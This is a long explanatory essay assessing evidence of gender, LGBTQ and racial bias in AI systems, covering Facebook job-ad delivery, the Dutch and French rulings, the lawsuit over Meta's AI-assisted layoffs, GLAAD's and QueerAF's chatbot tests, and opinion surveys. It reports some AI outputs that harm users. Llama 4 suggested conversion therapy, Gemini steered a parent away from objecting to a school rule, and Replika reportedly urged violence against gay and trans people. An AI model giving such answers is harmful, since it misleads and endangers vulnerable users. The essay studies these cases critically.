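The training data in this case is mainly a record of what users did, rather than web text. Facebook auctions each ad space on a user's screen, and an ad's chance of winning depends on how likely the software predicts the user is to click. Suppose an employer will pay €1 per click on an ad for a mechanic's job, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the ad to a man is then worth 3 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If rival advertisers offer 2 cents for either, Facebook shows the job ad to all of the men and none of the women. The real auction is more complicated, and predictions differ from person to person, but a modest difference in past clicks can produce a much larger difference in who sees the ad.

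Piotr Sapiezynski, who studied the system at Northeastern University, told AlgorithmWatch that an ad's gender split hardly changed while it ran. The software therefore seemed to set the audience as soon as the ad appeared, probably based on reactions to similar earlier ads. He called the mechanism "inherently conservative". Women who never see mechanic ads can't click on them, so later predictions are based on much the same data. Recruiting more women to Facebook wouldn't solve this, because women already make up a large share of its users. Meta could measure the effect by showing some job ads to randomly chosen users and comparing their clicks with the predictions.

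A rival explanation doesn't depend on past clicks. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for science and technology careers that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached fewer women than men. They found that young women are more expensive to reach because advertisers compete harder for them. In the example above, if both sexes were equally likely to click but other advertisers offered more for women's attention, the ad would still go to men. Cost may well have added to the skew in the mechanic ads, but it can't explain why receptionist and nursery ads went overwhelmingly to women. Predictions about who will click are therefore more likely to be the main cause.

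#### Meta's defence

Meta replied that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. That answers the older complaint about targeting, but Global Witness hadn't selected a gender, and the audiences for its ads still divided by gender.

The company gave The Intercept (2021) a better defence, saying that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. If more men than women want to be mechanics, a mostly male audience for a mechanic job ad may reflect users' wishes. The Global Witness tests don't rule this out, because they recorded who saw the ads, not who would have been interested in them.

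A 2021 audit by Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues at the University of Southern California addressed a related objection, that men and women may differ in their qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) explains that US employment law can excuse a skew on that ground. The team therefore paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different gender balances, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men and the Instacart ad to a larger share of women. The team didn't find the same skew on LinkedIn. Women may still have been more interested in working for Instacart, and as The Intercept pointed out, the method couldn't show why Facebook's software distributed the ads this way.

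Women's average interest in a job matters less to a woman who already wants it. Real Women in Trucking filed a complaint against Facebook in the United States. Its president, the truck driver Desiree Wood, says truckers commonly look for work on Facebook. In a statement published by the law firm Gupta Wessler, she argues that hiding job ads from qualified women puts them at a disadvantage.

#### The Dutch and French rulings

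On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the institute treated job advertising on Facebook as a service under Dutch equality law. It held that the Global Witness research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute and didn't. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

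Because the burden of proof was divided this way, the complainants won without seeing Meta's model or data. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use gender as a data point, and the institute noted that Meta had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. The institute did not determine how much of the skew came from past clicks.

Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said the institute found no age discrimination, although some age groups had also seen the ads more than others, in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands lacked jurisdiction. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the ruling isn't binding, although a court that took up the case would have to consider it.

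France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, finding that Facebook treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

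A company can change the design of its ad system to address bias without waiting for users to click differently. To settle a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads, Meta agreed to build a system that reduces demographic disparities in who sees them. Global Witness complained in 2023 that the settlement applied only to housing ads in the United States.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

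Outsiders can't test layoff decisions the way they can test ad delivery, by buying ads and counting who sees them. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California over their selection for job cuts. Meta was eliminating about 8,000 jobs, nearly a tenth of its workforce. According to La Télé's *Meta accusé d'utiliser l'IA pour sélectionner les employés à licencier* (2026), the complaint alleges that a group of internal AI systems ranked employees by performance and productivity, and that the rankings fell for people who had taken parental or medical leave or asked for a disability accommodation. The plaintiffs say one of the systems was Metamate, an assistant built on a language model. They allege that it monitored communications and documents, along with productivity figures taken from keystrokes, screen captures, emails and web history.

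The reported claims concern leave and disability, not sex. They matter to women because mothers usually take more parental leave than fathers, so a score that treats an absence as low output would probably hurt women more. This can happen without any prejudice in the training data, because a program that counts documents and messages will give a low total to someone who was away for four months unless its designers adjust for the absence.

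Meta replied that people made the decisions and that it didn't use productivity metrics to choose whom to dismiss. Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals because the plaintiffs lacked direct evidence of how Meta had made its choices. "They were not in the rooms where it happened," he said, according to The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026). He left room to reconsider if more evidence emerged about AI's role, and set a hearing for August 24.

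Orrick denied the plaintiffs' request for an emergency order without finding that Meta's account is true. Such an order normally requires a strong enough case and harm that money couldn't repair later, and lost wages rarely count as such harm. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that Orrick said he would look more closely at four plaintiffs on work visas, who might suffer irreparable harm. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that he also saw "serious questions" in the case.

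The number of plaintiffs is weak evidence of discrimination. If 5,000 of roughly 80,000 employees had taken leave, a layoff of one in ten that ignored leave would dismiss about 500 of them. A useful test would compare the layoff rates of people who took leave and people who didn't, in similar jobs and with similar earlier reviews. Meta has those records. Its employees have agreed to private arbitration, which generally keeps them from suing as a group. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, pointed out that an employee who proved in arbitration that a system discriminates couldn't share the finding with colleagues.

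### Female voice assistants

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, objected in *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) that the voice assistants Siri (Apple), Alexa (Amazon) and Cortana (Microsoft) had female names or voices by default and responded to harassment with deflection or flirtation. The title was the reply Siri had given to a user who called it a sexist insult. UNESCO argued that these defaults and replies teach people to see women as obliging helpers who tolerate abuse. It called on companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults.

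Training data had little to do with voice assistants' female voices or their replies to insults, because companies chose the voices and staff wrote many of the replies. Siri's default voice was male in some versions, including British English. By the time UNESCO published its report "I'd Blush If I Could", Apple had already changed the Siri reply quoted in the title, and in 2021 it began asking English-speaking users to choose a voice.

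It is harder to establish whether such assistants change how people treat women. *How AI Fails Women* (2026), by the American research organisation Gender Equity Policy Institute, cites a report from Robin Labs, which makes voice assistants for drivers, that one in twenty logged interactions was sexually explicit. That figure alone can't show the effect of a female voice, because there is no male voice for comparison. The institute also cites controlled tests in which chatbots presented as women drew more sexualised and abusive language than those presented as men. Those tests support the claim that a female persona attracts abuse, but they don't measure whether the abuse carries over to real women, which is the most serious part of UNESCO's argument.

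### Two general warnings in 2026

In July 2026 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, warned that language models repeat stereotypes from biased text. Open Magazine's *AI Isn’t Neutral* summarises the findings. Models associated women with "home", "family" and "children" and men with "business", "executive" and "career". When researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "A woman is...", about 20% of the completions were sexist or misogynistic.

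These measurements closely match those in UNESCO's 2024 study of language models. The newest model in that study dated from 2023, so the measurements are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. It is plausible that the models absorbed bias from generations of biased text, but outputs alone can't confirm it. UN Women also cites research finding that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of their targets are women. Users chose the content of these videos, as they did for many of the Sora 2 videos, so the figures reveal little about training data.

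The Gender Equity Policy Institute's October 2026 report offers an explanation based on four mechanisms that it says recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven.

| Mechanism | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI systems learn from an unequal past | Measured gaps in outcomes, with an argument that old records caused them |
| They encode stereotypes and produce gendered outputs | Measured in tests of outputs |
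| They make bias harder to detect by presenting results as objective | Argument |
| Their biased output becomes training data for later models | Argument |

For the first mechanism, the institute cites a large American online lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier than their repayments justified. It also cites two criminal-justice tools that predict rearrest, where women were rearrested less often than men with the same score. This is a real error, but past unequal treatment need not have caused it. Suppose that among people with similar records 50% of men and 30% of women are rearrested, and that four-fifths of the people in the data are men. Even if every record is accurate, a model that ignores sex will give everyone a risk of 46% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%), which is too high for the women and slightly too low for the men. Scoring men and women separately would correct the error,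 but treating the sexes differently raises its own legal objections.

The second mechanism has the most direct evidence. Language models mostly produced men when asked for an "intelligent" person and women when asked for a "beautiful" one. Given a description of a patient whose breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, rated panic or anxiety a more likely diagnosis when the patient was a woman.

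The claim about apparent objectivity is more about the people who read a score than the system that produced it. Researchers could test it by giving recruiters the same biased ranking, telling half that a colleague made it and half that a program did, and counting how many in each group noticed the bias.

Feedback is most plausible in systems like Facebook's, where the software can record clicks only on what it shows people. For chatbots, feedback depends on how much machine-written text developers put into the next model's training data and whether they filter or correct that text first. If they remove the sexist passages, the bias could shrink from one model to the next.

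## Complaints by LGBTQ people

Since 2017, LGBTQ people have complained that software meant to tell abuse from ordinary speech scores the names of their identities as negative or unsafe. Developers need such software to remove hateful passages from training data. Other complaints concern programs meant to infer gender or sexual orientation from a face and, more recently, the way chatbots discuss LGBTQ people.

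### Scored as negative or unsafe

In October 2017 Andrew Thompson, a journalist at Motherboard, tested a Google program that rated the feeling in a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). "I'm straight" scored 0.1 and "I'm a homosexual" scored −0.5. Neither sentence expresses a feeling, so both should have scored about zero. Google apologised.

Google didn't release the program's training texts, but the word "homosexual" probably appeared in them often in hostile sentences, since many gay people find the word clinical and avoid it, while opponents of gay rights still use it. This makes Thompson's pair of sentences an imperfect test. Comparing "I'm a homosexual" with "I'm a heterosexual" would show more clearly whether the program marked down the group or only the word.

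Earlier that year, LGBTQ video makers had noticed that YouTube's Restricted Mode, an optional setting meant to hide mature videos in places such as schools, was hiding their videos, including some with no sexual content. YouTube apologised and corrected what it called an error. The correction made 12 million videos visible again in that mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content.

In August 2019 a group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the company's software and reviewers restricted their videos, or removed advertising from them, because of words such as "gay" and "transgender" in the titles. YouTube denied that its systems did this. Three other YouTubers tested the claim that year by uploading near-empty videos with different titles. They reported that videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title lost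 their advertising and regained it when the testers replaced that word with one such as "happy". The test is better evidence than the plaintiffs' experiences because only the title changed.

The court never decided whether the software discriminated. In January 2021 Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the constitutional claim because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies such as YouTube. She also rejected a false advertising claim. The plaintiffs amended their complaint but didn't get the case to trial.

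### Gender and sexual orientation read from faces

Os Keyes, then a researcher at the University of Washington, argued in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) that automatic gender recognition rests on a mistaken idea of gender. Keyes read 58 papers on the technology. About 95% of them treated gender as binary, which leaves out nonbinary people, and 72% treated it as fixed for life, which leaves out people who transition. 60% treated it as determined by the body. GLAAD points out that the programs also misclassify people who aren't transgender but whose appearance doesn't match the software's model of a man or a woman.

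Training a program on more photographs might help it label more trans women "female", but only those whose faces fit the pattern it has learned. Adding a third label wouldn't help nonbinary people, because they have no common appearance. These errors may not matter to a shop that wants a rough count of male and female customers, but they can keep someone out of a changing room or stop them at a border gate if entry depends on the program's guess. Google and Microsoft chose to drop gender labels rather than change the training data. Google stopped labelling people in images as "man" or "woman" in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification from its face-analysis service.

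A missing category can also keep people from seeing job ads. GLAAD cites a 2021 investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that Google let employers withhold job ads from users of "unknown" gender, meaning those who hadn't identified themselves as male or female. About 100 advertisers had done so. Google said it would prohibit the practice.

#### The dispute over photographs and sexual orientation

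In September 2017 two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, reported that a program could detect sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges.

The 81% figure doesn't mean the program would be right about 81% of men in a crowd. The researchers gave an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. They used five photographs of each man, which made the program more accurate. The 100 men with the highest scores included 47 gay men, so the program would have flagged 53 straight men and missed 23 gay ones.

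GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, another American LGBTQ organisation, called the study "junk science". They objected that it covered only white people who were openly gay or straight and had posted pictures on dating sites, and that it included no bisexual or transgender people. They said the program had found a pattern in how that small group looked in its photographs, not a sign of sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski replied that they hoped they were wrong, but that they had used widely available tools to warn of a threat to privacy. If they were right, they argued, dismissing the study would leave gay people exposed. Both sides agreed about the danger to gay people. According to GLAAD, more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships.

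Later work mostly supported GLAAD's account of what the program had detected. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in make-up, glasses, facial hair and the angle at which they took their pictures. John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with new dating photographs. His program still did better than chance on heavily blurred faces, at 63% for men and 72% for women, so at least some of the signal didn't come from the shape of the face. The privacy risk remains, because a photograph can reveal someone's sexual orientation through pose as well as facial shape. But the program's accuracy depends on its training data, and a model that has learned how openly gay people present themselves to possible partners would probably do worse on passport photographs.

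### GLAAD's "Build for Everyone"

GLAAD's June 2026 report extends the complaint to chatbots and image generators. It objects to training data that casts LGBTQ lives as "fringe" or treats equal rights as "controversial". GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "neutrality is no longer an option". GLAAD wants companies to train models on data that reflects LGBTQ people's lives, pay outside experts for their advice, and let independent researchers inspect the results.

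Most of the report's evidence comes from other people's work, including an April 2024 investigation in which Reece Rogers of *Wired* asked image generators for pictures of queer people. The people in the pictures tended to be young and white, with purple hair. Midjourney, one of the generators, showed lesbians with nose rings and stern expressions, and trans women in lingerie. A plausible explanation is that people rarely write "queer" in the caption of a picture of two middle-aged women buying groceries, but do write it under pictures from Pride marches. A program trained on captioned pictures would then learn to depict queer people from the pictures in which someone thought their sexuality worth mentioning. Better captions on existing pictures might correct this.

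GLAAD also cites UNESCO's 2024 study of language models, in which Meta's Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in roughly 70% of instances. GLAAD concedes that these findings come from "2024-era models", but the two models whose figures it quotes, Llama 2 and GPT-2, date from 2023 and 2019.

Leanna Garfield of GLAAD's social media safety program argues in GO Magazine's *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy* that a single bias can spread widely because thousands of apps run on a few companies' models. This is a good reason to examine the underlying models first. But app makers add their own instructions and guardrails, so a bias in a model won't necessarily appear in every product built on it.

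#### Llama 4 and conversion therapy

GLAAD's own main finding concerns conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, which all major American medical and mental health organisations condemn. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Jenni Olson of GLAAD saw this as a warning sign, and GLAAD asked the model for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". Both people who promote conversion therapy and people struggling with their sexuality use that phrase.

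Olson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, that the first answer was good. It described conversion therapy as harmful and suggested supportive organisations. The answers to the second and third prompts pointed to groups that encourage people to stop being gay. One read: "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." The model added that the treatment was controversial, according to The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*.

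The incident is well documented, because GLAAD published a screenshot, the wording of the prompt, the model's name and the month. A parent or teenager who stopped after the first answer would have received sound advice. How often the problem occurred is unknown, because GLAAD hasn't reported how many conversations it ran or how many went wrong.

The cause is also uncertain. GLAAD blames biased data in general. Meta, by contrast, says in the release note quoted by The Advocate that language models tend to lean left because of "the types of training data available on the internet". Both claims can be true, because a model can lean left overall and still respond badly to one phrase. If promoters of conversion therapy wrote most of the web pages that contain "unwanted same-sex attraction", a model would learn to follow the phrase with their advice. In that case, the bad answers should disappear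 when someone describes the same worry in different words.

Post-training or Meta's standing instructions to the model could also be responsible. Meta said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). A model trained to refuse less and present both sides might list conversion therapy as one of them. Meta lets the public download Llama 4 both before and after post-training, so researchers could give both versions the same text. If only the post-trained version brought up conversion therapy, post-training would be the likely cause.

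Meta's own policies prohibit promoting conversion therapy on its platforms. Axios and The Advocate quote the company's general aim of removing political bias but no reply to GLAAD's finding. Olson told Hendrix that GLAAD doesn't know whether the model still gives such answers. She also pointed out that in January 2025 Meta changed its content rules to let users call LGBTQ people mentally ill. Those rules govern what people post, and nobody has shown that they influenced the model. Later in 2025 Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a campaigner against diversity programs, to advise it on political bias in AI. GO Magazine reports that the appointment was part of a settlement of Starbuck's lawsuit, which alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 Capitol riot.

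#### The charge of censorship

Conservative critics see GLAAD's demands as an attempt to control what AI systems may say. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* accuses GLAAD of wanting companies to censor homophobic speech but not gay expression. It also accuses the group of objecting when chatbots merely relay information it considers homophobic.

GLAAD is asking private companies to change their products, which isn't censorship in the legal sense. But a few companies' models now answer questions for a very large number of people, so a rule about what the models may say has a wide effect whoever proposes it. Whether the censorship objection succeeds depends on the topic. GLAAD says that following medical consensus is a matter of accuracy. This is a good answer for conversion therapy, because whether the treatment works and whether it harms people are factual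 questions. But accuracy alone can't justify GLAAD's request on equal rights. Laws on trans people's health care and use of public toilets are in fact controversial in the United States and Britain, so a chatbot that describes them that way is accurate. When GLAAD asks for a different description, it is asking companies to take its side, though it may be right to ask.

The critics' points about evidence are stronger. The Daily Caller News Foundation notes that GPT-2 was an old, non-commercial model and that the UNESCO study itself found large improvements in later models. It also traces GLAAD's most shocking quotation, in which the companion app Replika called for killing gay and transgender people, to anonymous Reddit posts that don't include the user's prompts, so nobody can tell whether the user asked the app to write something hateful. Neither criticism applies to the Llama 4 case.

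### QueerAF's test of three chatbots

Tests of more recent chatbots have found less open hostility. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (2025) reports that two language models, when asked real questions about trans identity from the website Quora, gave pro-trans answers even to highly transphobic prompts, though some answers were highly transphobic. Michael Ann DeVito, a researcher on the study, told Northeastern University (2026) that the models struggled once a question became at all complex, and especially with trans medical issues.

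*Trans people framed as medical or legal issues* (Parsons, 2026) describes a newer test of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, published by the British LGBTQ news outlet QueerAF on October 31, 2026. Chloe Turner of Goldsmiths in London, who researches disinformation about trans people, led the work. Turner drew on questions and concerns from more than 180 readers and wrote some of the prompts in the voices of four invented people. Each chatbot received 168 questions about trans history, safety, policy, health care, personal experience and politics. QueerAF found at least one legal or medical term in 94% of the 504 answers.

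QueerAF had expected largely transphobic answers but reported that it didn't find them. Its *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two-thirds. These figures deserve some trust because an advocacy outlet has little reason to invent results that weaken its own case, although other raters might have judged some answers differently.

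#### What the 94% figure measures

One listed term is a low threshold for calling an answer medical or legal. If each sentence in a 20-sentence answer independently had a 13% chance of containing such a term, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. Chatbots could therefore produce QueerAF's headline figure even if, on average, more than 17 of the 20 sentences contained no listed term. The list was also broad, covering laws, court rulings, the National Health Service and clinical language. Parsons counts "biological", "psychological" and "developmental" as clinical framing.

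Many of the questions also invite such terms. An explanation of how to get treatment in Britain has to mention the health service, and a question about school toilets is partly a question about the Equality Act. "Why are some people transgender?" asks for a cause, and all three chatbots replied with a mixture of biological, social or psychological factors, as they probably would if asked why some people are left-handed.

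Yet the choice of topics can't explain the whole result. If the six topics had equal numbers of questions, each produced 84 answers. Even if every answer on health care, policy, safety and politics contained a legal or medical term, those would make up only 336 of the 474. The other 138 would have to come from history and personal experience, and would be 82% of the 168 answers on those topics. So the chatbots seem to have used at least one such term in most answers even where the question didn't call for it. Kyle Taylor, who worked on the project, writes in QueerAF that a chatbot asked what "non-binary" means might respond with a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex.

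A comparison group would show whether the chatbots treat trans people differently. QueerAF could ask the same questions about gay people, or about women who aren't transgender, wherever the wording makes sense. If 90% of those answers also contained a legal or medical term, the chatbots would be writing about most people this way, whereas a figure of 50% would be evidence that they treat trans people differently. Counting terms per hundred words would also help, because a longer answer has more chances to include one.

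*Gender trouble in language models*, a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how 16 models associate different gender labels with 110 illnesses. Many of the models associated mental illnesses with trans and gender-diverse people and physical illnesses with men. This result concerns associations with particular labels, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot's full answers treat trans people as a medical matter.

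#### Both sides, and the "neutral middle"

QueerAF also objects to how the chatbots balance opposing views. Asked how much risk trans women pose to other women in public toilets, Claude answered that the physical risk was "statistically negligible". It then described the issue as highly contested and set out the arguments of two groups that campaign against trans women's access alongside those of two trans-rights groups. QueerAF considers this more insidious than open transphobia (*Understand the LGBTQIA+ news*, 2026). But Claude put the evidence first and stated it plainly, whereas in the Llama 4 case a discredited treatment appeared as an option for the user to explore.

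The objection is stronger where the chatbots didn't mention a dispute. About a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms drew on the Cass Review, a 2024 report on gender services for children in England, and only a handful of those mentioned that it is disputed. QueerAF calls the review "widely discredited", but that is also one-sided, because England's health service adopted its recommendations. An accurate answer would mention both the criticism and the review's official standing.

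Turner told Parsons that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is "not neutral at all", because it treats trans life as something for doctors and courts to rule on, with little place for what trans people know about themselves. By her argument, an answer can cite real reports and rulings, make no factual errors, and still distort its subject through its choice of whom to cite.

One of the invented users, Maureen, has a child who has just come out as trans. The school says the child must use either the toilets for their sex recorded at birth or a separate one. Maureen asks Gemini whether this is normal. Gemini replies that it is "completely normal" and, in the same calm tone, gives advice she had not asked for, suggesting that she concentrate on making the separate toilet practical "rather than raising an objection to the rule itself". Taylor adds that nobody else sees such a conversation, so nobody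 can correct it as readers might correct a newspaper.

Deferring to institutions is sometimes appropriate. Someone who asks what the law requires needs an answer based on the law, and a chatbot that relied on personal testimony over clinical evidence about a drug's effects could do real harm. Turner's criticism applies best to questions about what being trans is like or what a word means, because courts and clinics have no special knowledge of these. Researchers could test the criticism by counting the people and institutions cited in answers to those questions, and by asking trans readers what was missing.

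Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist, says in QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) that AI easily misses people who are less common in the data, but that the deeper problem is who defines the categories and decides which mistakes are acceptable. Scarce data is a poor explanation for QueerAF's results, because British newspapers, courts and officials have written a great deal about trans people. Trans people wrote little of that text, so a model could learn the institutions' vocabulary from it.

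Parsons attributes the answers to narratives common in the British media. But the test examined only the answers, and post-training could produce the same pattern if companies reward chatbots for citing official sources on health and law. Either such rewards or training on much the same web pages would explain why three companies' products gave such similar answers. If a model used just as many legal and medical terms before post-training as after, the pretraining text would be the better explanation.

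## Surveys, interviews and hearings

The readers who helped QueerAF test chatbots were volunteers, so they can't show how many LGBTQ people share QueerAF's concerns. A survey with a representative sample can. But most surveys ask about worry, and people can worry about an algorithm they have never encountered. Interviews and diaries record experience, which is closer to the facts, although someone whose post disappears may not know whether software removed it. To measure harm, researchers have to compare outcomes, such as a speech recogniser's error rates for Black and white speakers.

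### LGBT Tech's 2025 survey

The American advocacy group LGBT Tech and the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed 1,286 LGBTQ adults in the United States for the group's *ctrl+alt+lgbt* (2025). Of those surveyed, 68% said they were concerned about bias in algorithms, according to LGBT Tech's *Bias, Privacy, and Promise*, and 71% about bias in content moderation (platforms' hiding or removal of posts). Among transgender adults, 94% were concerned about biased moderation, though this figure doesn't measure concern about AI bias in general.

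LGBT Tech's *In a Year of Attacks, Digital Spaces Remain Essential for Transgender Lives* explains that the pollsters deliberately included extra transgender people. This could have raised the overall figures, but probably not by much. If a fifth of the sample was transgender, an overall figure of 71% would mean that about 65% of the other respondents were worried about moderation (0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 65% ≈ 71%). If only a tenth of LGBTQ adults are transgender, the correct overall figure would be about 68%. Pollsters also normally weight their results to correct for this.

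LGBT Tech says its respondents are more worried than the general public, comparing its figure of 68% with a Pew Research Center finding that 55% of American adults are concerned about AI bias. Pew counted only people who said they were "extremely" or "very" concerned. If LGBT Tech also counted people who were somewhat concerned, the two figures aren't comparable, and the real gap could be much smaller or absent.

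Of the same respondents, 73% thought AI could help LGBTQ people find accurate information about identity, health and legal rights, and 65% thought it could help combat harassment and hate speech. Since 71% worried about biased moderation, at least 36% (71 + 65 − 100) must have both had that worry and thought AI could help combat harassment. These views are compatible because a program that removes hate speech is a moderation program, and people who want one have good reason to worry that it will also remove their own posts.

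In the same survey, 90% of transgender adults and 68% of all respondents said they had been harassed online. This may explain some of the worry, but it isn't evidence of biased software because other users did the harassing. LGBT Tech's *ctrl+alt+lgbt* (2026) comes closer to the complaint, since "meaningful shares" of that year's respondents reported takedowns, reduced visibility or account penalties. Showing unequal treatment would also require asking people who aren't LGBTQ how often this happens to them. Transgender respondents to the 2026 survey were among the least likely to use AI services or to expect any benefit from them.

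*Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) reports similar distrust in an academic survey of more than 700 Americans, which oversampled trans people, nonbinary people, disabled people and racial minorities. Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI, and trans people were significantly more negative than people who aren't trans. Among people who aren't trans, women were more negative than men.

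Haimson's team was studying what trans people thought of augmented reality and decided to run the survey because participants kept expressing doubts about AI without being asked, The Advocate reports. The survey questions therefore probably didn't create these worries. Haimson told the University of Michigan School of Information (2025) that people who are wary of AI have often dealt with systems that misidentified or excluded them. This is plausible, but the questions he describes were about attitudes, such as whether AI would improve people's lives, and attitudes alone can't confirm it.

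### Whose views designers consider

In August 2024 Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how well the people who design AI take the experiences and views of different groups into account. It asked the same question of AI experts drawn from the speakers and authors at recent AI conferences. The table gives the percentages who answered "very well" or "somewhat well", as reported in Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

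| Group whose views designers consider | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| White adults | 40% | 73% |
| Asian adults | 25% | 50% |
| Black adults | 19% | 27% |
| Hispanic adults | 17% | 25% |
| Men | 42% | 75% |
| Women | 27% | 44% |

Around 40% of the public had no opinion on these questions, so the 19% for Black adults leaves roughly 40%, not 81%, who think designers do badly.

Pew Research Center calls the differences between racial groups' answers "mostly modest", so the belief that designers pay more attention to white people is not limited to Black Americans. Pew surveyed too few Black experts to report their views, and says this shortage reflects the makeup of the field.

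Men and women disagreed more. Among the public, 33% of men and 22% of women thought designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well. Among experts, 50% of men and 27% of women thought so. Ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain the experts' disagreement, since both sexes work in it, but their answers are still opinions about colleagues. Female experts were also far more worried about bias than male experts. Among the public, men and women were about equally worried about bias, although women were more pessimistic about AI in general, with 18% expecting to benefit personally, compared with 31% of men.

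None of these answers shows what is in the training data. Designers could consult Black people at length and still train a model on text written mostly by white people.

### Heavy use alongside distrust

Black Americans use chatbots at least as much as white Americans do. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2024, 31% of both Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of white teenagers. Pew's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) reports that 49% of Black adults and 46% of white adults used chatbots in February 2026. That difference could easily be chance. Asian adults used them most, at 70%.

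In the Michigan survey, Black participants were also more positive about AI than white participants. Haimson calls this surprising and suggests it may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to technology. He warns it doesn't show that AI is working well for Black communities.

One reason people can both use AI and distrust it is that they often use one system and distrust another. A student can find ChatGPT helpful with algebra and still object to a program that ranks job applications. The student chooses to open the chatbot, but an employer or a police department decides whether to run software on someone else. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

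People may also compare AI with whatever it would replace. The Black-led news outlet Capital B described an earlier Pew survey on hiring in which 47% of Black adults who considered racial bias in hiring a problem thought AI could reduce it, and 20% thought AI would make it worse. They were more sceptical than white respondents, 54% of whom expected an improvement. Still, more Black respondents expected AI to help than to do harm, perhaps because they had a low opinion of human recruiters.

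Heavy use by Black teenagers is weak evidence that chatbots treat them equally well, because a chatbot can be worth using even if it works better for other people. If it explains problems correctly to one student nine times in ten and to another eight times in ten, both may be better off than with no tutor.

Group averages also don't show who holds which view. The Black teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework and the Black adults who distrust hiring software are mostly different people. Researchers would have to ask the same people about the same system to find out how often one person both uses and distrusts it. The combination isn't specific to Black Americans. About half of American adults use chatbots, yet more of them expect AI to affect them badly than well, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew also found that 52% of adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about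 the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

### Black users of speech recognition

*"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive"* (2021), by Zion Mengesha, Courtney Heldreth and colleagues, drew on diaries that 30 African Americans kept about using voice technology. Diaries can show what it is like to use a system that keeps failing, which surveys reveal little about, and an entry made soon after an error relies less on memory than an interview months later. Participants described errors that made them think about their race or where they came from, and felt that the technology had been made for someone else. They also changed how they spoke so that the software would recognize their speech.

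Christina Harrington and colleagues found the same adjustment among 30 older Black adults with low incomes, who asked a Google Home speaker questions about health. The title of their paper, *"It's Kind of Like Code-Switching"* (2022), refers to changing one's dialect to suit the listener, which many Black Americans already do at work. Here, people looking for medical information have to work out how to phrase a question for the machine as well as what to ask.

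Samples of 30 can't establish how common these experiences are, and neither study shows on its own that white users have fewer of them. White speakers with strong regional accents also repeat themselves to voice assistants. Audits comparing error rates have found that speech recognisers make more mistakes with Black speakers, which supports the participants' suspicions.

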